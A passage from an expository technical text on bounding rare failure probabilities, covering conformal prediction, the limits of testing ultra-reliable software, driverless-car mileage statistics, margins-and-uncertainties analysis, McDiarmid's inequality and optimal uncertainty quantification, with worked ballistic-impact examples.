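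*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, sets a limit for the next case. Suppose a model predicts the response, and an engineer has recorded the error (the true response minus the prediction) in 19 earlier cases. If the twentieth case is of the same kind, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/20. Adding the largest recorded error to the new prediction gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 95 percent. In general, with n recorded errors, a limit that fails with probability at most α is the new prediction plus the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

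Conformal prediction needs 19 cases where Wilks's bound needs 59, because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5 percent failure rate is an average over both the new case and the earlier ones. If an engineer keeps using the limit from one set of 19 errors, there is a 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent, chance that this limit fails more than 5 percent of the time. Wilks's 59 runs reduce that chance to 5 percent. The conformal guarantee is also an average over kinds of cases. If a tenth of all trips are in the rain, a limit that always holds in dry weather but only half the time in rain still holds on 95 percent of trips.

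Wilks's bound and the scenario approach assume that the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution that the system will meet in use. Conformal prediction needs only *exchangeable* data, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Draws without replacement from one batch of steel are exchangeable but not independent. Both assumptions fail if conditions change between testing and use. Fifty-nine braking tests on one dry afternoon provide little more information about the effect of weather than one test would, and they give no guarantee for braking on ice.

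### The case against testing for ultra-high reliability

Software can have a failure probability even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the faults are there from the start but the inputs arrive at random, so the failures do too. If each input triggers a fault with probability p and the program handles K inputs per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

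A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. With one copy of the system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long as these waits, even if no failures occurred.

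Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways around this, including *reliability growth models*, which use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable a program has become. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities reaches the required level, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, after 23 repairs. By then, the faults would be so rare that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

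Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait shrinks to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time, and testers also need time to check whether each answer was right. Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the program and have the versions vote on each output. The calculated failure probability is then valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low probabilities, and that experiments with multiple versions provided evidence against it.

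Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. If every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). For s = t this is one half, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000. Confidence in a billion hours without a failure requires about that much testing or a strong prior belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered sources for such a belief, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none that could justify a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

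According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Demonstrating even the highest failure rate allowed at that level, 10⁻⁸ per hour, would take 34,000 years of failure-free operation for a single unit.

Ultra-reliable software may still be possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern airliner has come from a failure to verify its systems against their safety requirements. The industry achieved this mainly with code reviews, static analysis (automatic checks of the program text) and tests. The accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But that record accumulated in service, after regulators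 had approved the aircraft on other grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing, since it covers all conditions. They think components based on machine learning are too poorly understood for this kind of argument. That leaves random tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, which in their judgment give very low confidence.

### Driverless cars

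Road deaths are frequent enough that testing might just be feasible. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

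That is the easiest of their three questions because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The table gives the miles required for each question, with the human rate per 100 million miles at the top of each column.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
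| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20 percent on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars' death rate were only 5 percent lower than that of human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

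Ten years later, Alphabet's Waymo has nearly reached the first figure by carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At its current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it will have passed 275 million in July.

However, there was at least one death during these miles. *Data*, a tucson.com article about Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. If this counts as a failure and is the only one, the upper bound is 4.7 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. With a second death, the bound would be 2.3. If nobody else dies, the bound will fall below 1.09 once the fleet has driven 435 million miles, which could happen in the spring of 2027.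 Counting the motorcyclist is arguably too strict, because the human rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles on the road, while this bound divides them by Waymo's miles alone. But excluding him after looking at the circumstances would bias the count in Waymo's favor.

The evidence on injuries is far better. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that is roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,000. With 180 events, chance alone causes an error of only about 7 percent in Waymo's rate. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because Waymo raises the human injury figures by 32 percent to allow for unreported crashes, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. The same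 article adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

An outside study supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an American insurers' institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The formula also assumes that all n tests are of the same system. Waymo has changed its software and its cars many times over 271 million miles, so the pooled figure is an average across many versions. Those miles were driven on city streets, mostly in a few warm places, while the RAND benchmark covers every kind of American road. The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human death rate was 1.73 in 1994.

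Deaths may well have fallen by a similar amount to injuries, but inferring this from the drop in injuries requires an assumption about how severe and mild crashes are related, which the mileage alone doesn't establish. The following two methods make such assumptions explicit.

### Extrapolating from the largest responses

*Extreme value theory* uses the sizes of the largest responses, which the failure-free bound ignores. A theorem from the 1970s shows that for most common distributions, the part above a high enough level u has nearly the same shape. The failure probability is then approximately

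P[Y ≥ a] ≈ P[Y > u] × (1 + ξ(a − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Y is the response, σ is a scale parameter and ξ is a shape parameter. When ξ = 0, the second factor becomes exp(−(a − u)/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail than this exponential (the Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has ξ = 0.2), and a negative ξ means the response has a fixed maximum. The engineer estimates σ and ξ from the responses above u and extends the curve to the threshold a.

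Suppose that 50 of 1,000 measured responses exceed u, and that the threshold lies 10σ above u. The failure-free bound is 3 in 1,000. The extrapolated probability depends on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Probability of reaching a |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

With 50 large responses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish these rows with any confidence. An interval for the failure probability that accounts for this uncertainty runs from zero to well above the value in the last row, though its upper end can still be below 3 in 1,000.

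The added assumption is that the curve seen between u and the largest observed response continues as far as a. This is plausible for wave heights or wind loads, where the same physics produces ordinary and extreme values. It fails if a new mechanism takes over before the response reaches a, such as a second part giving way once the first has bent. The sizes of earlier responses may give no warning of a software fault.

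### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can also add what they believe from other evidence, such as a design review. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the tests. Owhadi and colleagues object that the choice of prior is often too arbitrary for certifying rare events, and that the data may need as many samples to outweigh the prior as plain Monte Carlo would need. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a more cautious form. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with them.

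Take an emergency shutdown system that should fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. After studying the design, the assessor is 80 percent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁴, and is not willing to state anything more. The system then passes n tests. To find the worst prior, note that passed tests favour small values of p. The 80 percent does the claim least good at the largest value it may take, 10⁻⁴. The remaining 20 percent does the most harm just above 10⁻³, where the claim is false but the tests are least likely to reveal it. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the claim is true:

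0.8 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.8 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.2 (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ].

Under the least favorable prior that fits the stated belief, the assessor's degree of belief in the claim starts at 80 percent, rises to 91 percent after 1,000 passes and reaches 95 percent after 1,731. The failure-free bound needs 2,995 passes to reach 95 percent, but that figure is a confidence level rather than a degree of belief.

The reduction in testing depends on the stated belief. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure needs 830 passes, but one who is 50 percent sure needs 3,270, which is more than would be needed without a prior. The belief must also be about a stricter bound than the one being claimed. If the assessor is 80 percent sure only of the claim itself, that p is at most 10⁻³, no number of passes will raise that confidence, because the worst prior puts the good systems at 10⁻³ and the bad ones just above it, where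 no test can tell them apart.

The method doesn't make it practical to prove a bound of 10⁻⁹ by testing either. Even an assessor who is 90 percent sure that the software contains no faults would need about 750 million failure-free runs to be 95 percent sure that p is at most 10⁻⁹. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure of this needs no tests, and the certificate then rests entirely on that belief.

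## How can failure be bounded when the input distribution is unknown?

Engineers may know how far each input to a system can vary even when they cannot test the system millions of times and do not know the distribution of its inputs. For example, a buyer of steel plates can reject any plate whose thickness falls outside a set range without knowing how thicknesses are distributed within that range. Bounds that use such limited knowledge grew out of work on nuclear weapons, which the United States stopped testing in the early 1990s.

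### Margins and uncertainties

Without test explosions, the American weapons laboratories had to use simulations, old test records and smaller experiments to judge whether an ageing weapon would still work. In the early 2000s they began to organise these judgments under the name *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). Analysts split the weapon's operation into steps that must each succeed. For each step they estimate a margin M, the distance between the expected performance and the minimum needed, and an uncertainty U, how far these estimates could be off. A ratio M/U well above 1 is a reason for confidence.

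*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON group of US government science advisers, illustrates the idea with a petrol engine. The fuel ignites only if the spark has enough energy. Suppose a normal spark has 30 millijoules, ignition takes 20, and a spark may fall short of normal by up to 4. The margin M is 10, the uncertainty U is 4, and M/U is 2.5. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, which gives 1.5 for the same engine, and they note that others may define the margin differently.

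The required ratio depends on what U means. If U is an absolute limit on the shortfall, any ratio above 1 (without the subtraction) guarantees success. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, M/U is the reliability index β, and a ratio of 1 leaves a failure probability of 16 percent. With heavy tails, the ratio has to be much higher. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* called QMU sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. The laboratories tried to make U cover every possible deviation, but they wanted ratios well above 1 because they knew they might have missed some.

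The ratio can be misleading. In *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, Timothy Wallstrom of Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one weapon that passes the QMU criterion with a reliability of only 83 percent and another that fails it with a reliability of 99.99 percent (Wallstrom, 2011). Both figures follow if U is two standard deviations. The first weapon has four steps, each with a margin just over two standard deviations. Every ratio exceeds 1, but the probability that all four steps succeed is only 0.954⁴, or 83 percent. In the second weapon, one step depends on four independent errors of equal size. Adding up their uncertainties gives a U of eight standard deviations of a single error. But independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation only twice that of a single error. A margin just short of U therefore fails the criterion even though it is nearly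 four standard deviations of the sum, and the combined error very rarely exceeds it.

The ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, combines random variation with lack of knowledge. The National Academies compare a design in which 90 percent of the devices work with one in which either all work or none do, and experts are 90 percent sure that all do. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent in the first case but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, object that a decision maker who sees only the ratios cannot tell how analysts arrived at U. Much of U comes from expert judgment. Eardley and colleagues estimated informally that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, or 2 percent, had surprised the experts who planned them.

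### McDiarmid's inequality

*Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) gave the ratio a definite probabilistic meaning using Colin McDiarmid's 1989 inequality. The inequality requires the mean response and a measure of how strongly each input can affect the response.

This measure is the *oscillation* D_i of input i, the largest change in the response when that input moves anywhere within its range and all the others stay fixed. The fixed values matter, because a change in one input may have little effect at some settings of the others and a large effect at others. D_i is the largest effect at any setting. The *diameter* D combines the oscillations of all n inputs:

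D = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_n²).

If the inputs are independent and the mean response lies below the threshold a by a margin M = a − E[G(X)], then

P[G(X) ≥ a] ≤ exp(−2M²/D²).

The uncertainty U is therefore the diameter. The inequality holds for any response function with these oscillations and any distribution of the inputs within their ranges that gives this mean.

Suppose a hundred independent inputs each add between 0 and 1 to the response, and the mean response is 50. The response can reach 100, but the diameter is √100 = 10. By the inequality, the probability that the response reaches 82.2 is at most one in a billion, because far more inputs than usual would have to be high at the same time. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*.

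The proof has three steps:

1. For any positive number λ, the quantity exp(λ(G − E[G])) is at least exp(λM) whenever the system fails. The failure probability is therefore at most exp(−λM) times the mean of that quantity.
2. Now reveal the inputs one at a time and update the expected response after each. Because the inputs are independent, revealing input i shifts the expected response by a random amount that averages zero and lies in an interval no wider than D_i. Such a shift multiplies the mean in step 1 by at most exp(λ²D_i²/8), by a result of Wassily Hoeffding.
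3. Together these factors give at most exp(λ²D²/8), so the failure probability is at most exp(−λM + λ²D²/8). The best choice, λ = 4M/D², makes this exp(−2M²/D²).

Setting the bound equal to the tolerance ε and solving for the ratio gives the certification criterion:

M/U ≥ √(½ ln(1/ε)).

| M/U | Guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 percent |
| 1 | 13.5 percent |
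| 1.22 | 5 percent |
| 1.86 | 10⁻³ |
| 2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3.22 | 10⁻⁹ |

A ratio of 1 would be enough if U were an absolute limit, but when U is the diameter, it guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 13.5 percent. The bound falls quickly as the ratio grows. Lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion takes 22 percent more margin, whereas the same improvement through testing would take a thousand times as many failure-free tests.

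If a system has several responses that must each stay within a limit, Lucas and colleagues add up the bounds. Two responses that each have a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 1 give a combined bound of 27 percent, the same as a single response with a ratio of 0.81. Analysts cannot combine the margins and the uncertainties separately, and the response with the lowest ratio usually contributes most of the sum.

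### An estimated mean

Engineers rarely know the mean response exactly. They can estimate it from n independent trials, but the estimate may be too low, so they reduce the margin by

α = D √(ln(1/ε′) / 2n),

where 1 − ε′ is the confidence level. This follows from applying McDiarmid's inequality to the average of the trials, whose diameter is D/√n. With 100 trials and 95 percent confidence, α is 0.12 diameters. The ratio needed for a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ therefore rises from 3.22 to 3.34. A hundred trials can thus be enough where counting failures would take three billion, provided that the engineer knows the diameter and the system has that much margin.

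The trials must still draw their inputs from the distribution that the system will meet in use, because the mean response depends on that distribution. Lucas and colleagues stress that only the ranges of the inputs need be known, not their distributions, but this is true only of the diameter. If an engineer simulates the trials with an assumed distribution, the bound is valid only if the true mean is no closer to the threshold than the simulated mean.

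### Replacing most experiments with a model

Finding the diameter by experiment would take a great many tests, because the engineer has to search the whole range of every input for the largest changes. A surrogate model F makes most of that search cheap. The real response is the model's prediction plus the model's error, G = F + (G − F), so a change in any input changes G by at most the change in F plus the change in the error. It follows that

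D_G ≤ D_F + D_(G−F).

*Building a Framework for Predictive Science* (McKerns, Strand and colleagues, 2012) uses this sum, D_F + D_(G−F), as a cautious value of U. D_F can be computed without experiments, so experiments are needed only to establish D_(G−F), which is how much the model's error varies. If D_F is 10 and D_(G−F) is 2, U is 12, and the margin needed for a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is 38.6, compared with 32.2 when U is 10.

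To measure how much the model's error varies, engineers run the model and the experiment with the same inputs, then change one input and run both again. They look for the change that shifts the error most. A model that is always wrong by the same amount adds nothing to the diameter, although the engineer has to correct the mean. Lucas and colleagues expect the error of a good model to vary much less than the response itself, so that a few experiments are enough. With a poor model, engineers may need as many experiments as they would without one.

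Real systems also respond to inputs that the model leaves out. Engineers can detect the effect of these inputs by repeating an experiment with the known inputs unchanged. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) gives an example from plate-impact tests, in which two shots with the same plate thickness, angle and speed left holes of different sizes. No formula that uses only those three inputs can match both results, so D_(G−F) has to include the largest difference between such repeats, which a few repeats are unlikely to reveal.

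### The plate-impact problem

The best-known test case for these bounds is the steel-ball example from the first section, in which a shot fails if it makes no hole in the plate. The gun, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), fires a ball 1.778 millimetres across, and both ball and plate are made of 440C steel. Three inputs are uncertain: the plate's thickness h, the angle θ between the ball's path and the perpendicular to the plate, and the ball's speed v.

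Owhadi and colleagues use a formula that predicts the area of the hole in square millimetres, with seven constants fitted to 56 shots:

area = 10.39 (h/1.778)^0.476 (cos θ)^1.03 [tanh(v/v₀ − 1)]^0.468,

where v₀ = 0.579 (h/(cos θ)^0.448)^1.40 is the speed, in kilometres per second, below which the ball makes no hole. For the thickest plate hit head-on, v₀ is 2.29. At exactly that speed, the ball would make a hole of 8.86 square millimetres in the thinnest plate. No other setting of angle and speed gives a larger difference, so 8.86 is the oscillation for thickness.

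| Input | Range | Oscillation (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate thickness | 1.524 to 2.667 mm | 8.86 |
| Angle | 0 to 30 degrees | 4.17 |
| Speed | 2.1 to 2.8 km/s | 7.20 |

The diameter is √(8.86² + 4.17² + 7.20²) = 12.15 square millimetres. Owhadi and colleagues assume that the three inputs are independent and that the mean area is between 5.5 and 7.5. In the worst case the mean is 5.5 above the failure threshold of zero, so M/U is 0.45 and the failure probability is at most

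exp(−2 × 5.5² / 12.15²) = 66.4 percent.

This bound is valid if the formula is exact, but it is nearly useless, and a better gun would not change that. The largest hole the formula gives within these ranges is about 9.5 square millimetres. If every shot made a hole of that size, none would fail, yet the bound would still be 30 percent. Part of the looseness comes from McDiarmid's inequality itself, since Owhadi and colleagues get a bound of 43.7 percent from the same information as the original bound.

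### Systems with few important inputs

*On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (Wallstrom, 2013) shows that such results are typical of systems with only a few important inputs. It compares the margin that the inequality requires with the largest possible deviation. If four inputs each add between 0 and 25 to the response, and the mean response is 50, the response again lies between 0 and 100, but the diameter is 50 instead of 10. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the inequality then requires a margin of 161, even though a margin just above 50 would make failure impossible.

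To measure how evenly the inputs share the uncertainty, Wallstrom defines an effective number of inputs:

n_eff = (D₁ + … + D_n)² / (D₁² + … + D_n²).

The effective number of inputs, n_eff, equals the actual number n if all the oscillations are the same and approaches 1 if a single input dominates. When the mean is midway between the lowest and highest response, McDiarmid's inequality can improve on the worst case only if n_eff is greater than 2 ln(1/ε), which is about 41 for a tolerance ε of 10⁻⁹. The requirement can fall to about 10 if the mean is close to the safe end of the range. The plate-impact problem has an n_eff of 2.8, and the computer models that Wallstrom examined often had an n_eff of three or four.

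Passing this test does not make the bound practical. If the design allows a margin of only a tenth of the response's range, a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ requires more than a thousand effective inputs. Wallstrom concedes that the worst-case margin is often unattainable too, so neither bound helps for many systems. He adds that using the worst case is equivalent to the original form of QMU, with U as an absolute limit.

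The inequality gives a weak bound because it uses so little information about the inputs. It must hold even if each input is at one end of its range half the time and at the other end the rest of the time, which engineers often know to be impossible. A better bound has to use some of that knowledge.

### Dividing the input space

One way to add it is to cut the ranges of the inputs into smaller boxes. According to *Uncertainty quantification via codimension one domain partitioning and a new concentration inequality* (2010), a disadvantage of McDiarmid's inequality is its global view of the response. A large oscillation in one corner of the input space loosens the bound everywhere. With boxes, the engineer applies the inequality inside each one, using the mean and the diameter for that box, and then averages the results:

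P[failure] ≤ Σ P[box] × exp(−2M²/D²), with M and D taken separately for each box.

In the plate-impact problem, a single cut halfway through the thickness range makes a large difference. For the thinner plates, the oscillations fall to about 2.7, 1.9 and 2.8 square millimetres and the diameter to 4.4. For the thicker plates, the diameter is still 11. Suppose each group contains half the plates, and the mean area is 7 for the thinner plates and 4 for the thicker ones, which keeps the overall mean at 5.5. The bound is then 0.6 percent for the thinner plates and 77 percent for the thicker ones, or 39 percent overall. The next cuts should go through the thicker group, because it contains every setting at which a shot can fail.

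*Uncertainty quantification via codimension-one partitioning* (2011) proves that suitable cuts bring the bound as close to the true failure probability as the engineer likes. But each cut requires more information, because the engineer needs the probability of each box and the mean response inside it. With very small boxes, that amounts to knowing the input distribution, which the method was meant to avoid. If the engineer estimates the means from samples, every box needs its own correction and enough samples to keep that correction small. A variant, *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025), applies such regional information to a steel ball striking a magnesium plate, with ten uncertain inputs.

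### A magnesium plate with ten uncertain properties

Magnesium alloys could make armour lighter, but researchers understand their behaviour under impact less well than that of steel or aluminium. *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys* (Sun, 2022) simulates a steel ball 4.76 millimetres across hitting a magnesium alloy plate 9.5 millimetres thick at 1,000 metres per second. The response is the ball's speed after it passes through the plate, and the plate fails if that speed reaches a chosen threshold. The ten uncertain inputs are the constants in two standard formulas, one for how the metal deforms and one for how it breaks.

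The oscillations range from 42 to 131 metres per second, and Sun gives a diameter of 301. They depend on more than how uncertain each constant is. The constant for how the metal hardens as it deforms is the most uncertain, varying by 34 percent either way, but it has only the fifth-largest oscillation. The constants for fracture contribute more than those for deformation, so Sun suggests improving the alloy's resistance to fracture first.

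The uncertainty is spread fairly evenly, with an n_eff of about nine, but the bound is still loose. Sun estimated a mean exit speed of 682 metres per second from 12,000 random simulations. For a threshold of 1,000, the margin is 318, and McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound of 11 percent on the failure probability. The true probability is zero, because a ball that hits a stationary plate at 1,000 metres per second cannot leave it faster. In Sun's comparison, the bound is above the simulated failure probability at every threshold, as a valid bound should be.

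Some of the calculation's assumptions are weaker than the name "rigorous" implies. The ranges for the five deformation constants are 95 percent confidence intervals. If such intervals are independent, all five contain their true values only about 77 percent of the time, and the bound does not cover the remaining cases. For the constants that govern breaking, Sun found few published ranges and assumed 10 percent either way. The old objection to QMU now applies to the inputs. Analysts no longer need to guess the tail of the response, but they assign zero probability to input values outside the chosen ranges.

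Sun also estimated the mean by drawing each constant uniformly from its range. The resulting bounds cover only distributions whose mean exit speed is no higher than this estimate, although he writes that they cover every distribution within the ranges. A batch of plates with consistently poor properties could have a higher mean.

### Finding the true oscillations

An oscillation is the largest change in the response anywhere in the input space, so finding it requires searching the whole space. Testing only small changes around a typical setting may miss the point at which the plate starts to break differently. Wallstrom notes that trying just two values for each of ten inputs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, and the largest change may lie between those values.

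Sun used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates found so far and randomly combines and alters them to make new ones. The searches began to settle after 200 to 300 rounds of 48 new candidates each. Each candidate is a pair of settings and requires two simulations, which adds up to roughly 20,000 to 30,000 simulations per constant, or at least 190,000 for all ten. The random sample used only 12,000 simulations, but for six of the ten constants, the search found exit speeds outside the sample's range.

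The search takes the same amount of computation whatever the tolerance, so it has an advantage over plain Monte Carlo when failures are very rare. If the input distribution were known, 190,000 plain Monte Carlo runs could estimate a failure probability of about 5 in 10,000 to within 10 percent, but they could not estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ that accurately.

A search that stops too early is dangerous because it can miss the largest change, which leads the engineer to underestimate U and report a bound that is too low. Suppose the true ratio is 2.63, which guarantees a failure probability of at most one in a million. If the search finds only 80 percent of the diameter, the apparent ratio is 3.29, and the engineer would claim a bound of 4 in 10 billion. A genetic algorithm's output doesn't prove that it has found the maximum. The problem is worse when searching for the model's error, because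 every step takes a physical experiment.

### Dependent inputs

McDiarmid's inequality can fail badly if the inputs are not independent. In the example with a hundred inputs between 0 and 1, suppose that a common cause, such as the weather, sets all of them to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half. The mean is still 50 and the diameter still 10, so the formula still gives a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻²² that the response reaches 100. The actual probability is 1/2.

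Independence is plausible for the Caltech gun, where the thickness of a plate has no obvious influence on the speed of the ball. It is harder to defend for the magnesium plate, because researchers usually fit several material constants to the same measurements, so an error in one tends to accompany an error in another. The constants may also be fixed properties of the alloy that researchers know imperfectly. The same errors would then affect every plate, as in the National Academies' example of devices that all work or all fail.

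Lucas and colleagues note that independence is not strictly necessary, because mathematicians have extended the inequality to some kinds of dependent inputs. A simpler remedy is to treat a group of dependent inputs as one input, whose oscillation is the largest change in the response when the whole group changes together. The result is valid if the groups are independent of each other, but the diameter grows. In the weather example, all hundred inputs form a single group with an oscillation of 100. The bound on the probability of reaching 100 is then exp(−½), or 61 percent, which is above the true 50 percent.

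## What is the tightest bound that the available information allows?

For the plate-impact shots, McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound of 66.4 percent on the failure probability. Part of that figure comes from the inequality itself, which is easy to use but inexact. *Optimal uncertainty quantification* (OUQ) removes this part. Owhadi and colleagues compute the bound by optimisation, finding the case with the highest failure probability among all those that agree with what the engineer knows. No valid upper bound based on the same information can be lower than that probability.

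### The admissible set and the three verdicts

Each case, or *scenario*, is a pair: a response function f and an input distribution μ. The *admissible set* 𝒜 contains every pair that agrees with the known physical laws, the test results and the expert judgments the engineer accepts. If all of this information is correct, the real pair (G, P) is somewhere in the set, but the engineer cannot tell which pair it is. The optimal bounds are the extreme failure probabilities in the set:

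L(𝒜) = the smallest value of μ[f(X) ≥ a] over all (f, μ) in 𝒜,

U(𝒜) = the largest value of μ[f(X) ≥ a] over all (f, μ) in 𝒜.

The true failure probability lies between L and U, which are strictly an infimum and a supremum because scenarios may approach these values without reaching them. An engineer who claimed an upper bound below U would be ignoring a scenario that the information allows and in which the system fails more often than claimed.

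Comparing the two bounds with the tolerance ε gives one of three verdicts:

- If U ≤ ε, certify the system. It is safe even in the worst admissible scenario.
- If L > ε, de-certify it. It is unsafe even in the best one.
- If L ≤ ε < U, the information cannot decide the question, because some admissible scenarios are safe and others are not.

Owhadi and Scovel (2015) point out in *Towards Machine Wald* that in the third case an authority can still refuse the system for lack of information.

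The floor beam can receive any of the three verdicts, depending on the tolerance. Suppose the engineer knows only that the year's heaviest load is below 25 kilonewtons per metre with 90 percent probability, between 25 and 30 with 9.9 percent, and above 30 with 0.1 percent. The beam fails at 27.8. The loads between 25 and 30 could all lie above 27.8 or all below it, so U is 10 percent and L is 0.1 percent. The engineer can certify the beam at a tolerance of 10 percent, cannot decide at 1 percent, and must de-certify it at 0.01 percent.

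The same rule works for several independent inputs, whose sub-ranges divide the input space into boxes. U is the total probability of the boxes that contain any failing point, and L is the total for the boxes in which every point fails. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* shows that these two totals are the "plausibility" and "belief" of evidence theory, an older method for reasoning with incomplete probabilities.

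A new fact can only remove scenarios from the admissible set, so it cannot raise U or lower L.

### The seesaw

The simplest optimal bound that uses an average dates from the nineteenth century. It limits how often a response can reach a threshold a when the response always lies between 0 and 1 and the engineer knows that its mean is m, which is below a.

Owhadi and colleagues picture a seesaw that runs from 0 to 1 and pivots at m, with one pound of modelling clay to spread along it. The share of the clay at each point is the probability of that response, and the seesaw has to balance because the mean is m. The aim is to put as much clay as possible at or beyond a. Clay on the right should sit exactly at a, where it has the least leverage, and clay on the left should sit at 0, where it has the most. If p is the share at a, the seesaw balances when pa = m, so

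P[G(X) ≥ a] ≤ m/a.

For a mean of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, Markov's inequality limits the probability of reaching the threshold to 25 percent. In the worst case, a quarter of the responses are exactly 0.8 and the rest are zero.

The lower bound here is zero, because every response could equal 0.2. It is positive only if the mean m is above the threshold a. The failure probability is then at least (m − a)/(1 − a), which we get by setting the failing responses to 1 and the others just below a. With a mean of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, at least half the responses fail.

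Owhadi and Scovel trace this kind of problem to Pafnuty Chebyshev, who asked how much a segment of an uneven rod can weigh, given the rod's length, weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia. Chebyshev gave an answer, and his student Andrei Markov proved it. If the rod's mass stands for probability, the centre of gravity is the mean, and the moment of inertia gives the variance.

For the floor beam, where the yearly maximum load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, the tightest upper bound on the failure probability is 6.2 percent. In the worst case, the maximum load is exactly 27.8 in 6.2 percent of years and about 19.5 in the rest. The normal and Gumbel curves gave failure probabilities of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 260 with the same mean and standard deviation, so nearly all of the reduction from 6.2 percent came from the choice of curve.

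### Why a few values per input are enough

A distribution over a continuous range can take infinitely many forms, so a computer cannot try them all. But in both examples, the worst distribution puts all its probability on just two values. Owhadi and colleagues prove that something similar holds for a large class of problems, a result they call the *reduction theorem*.

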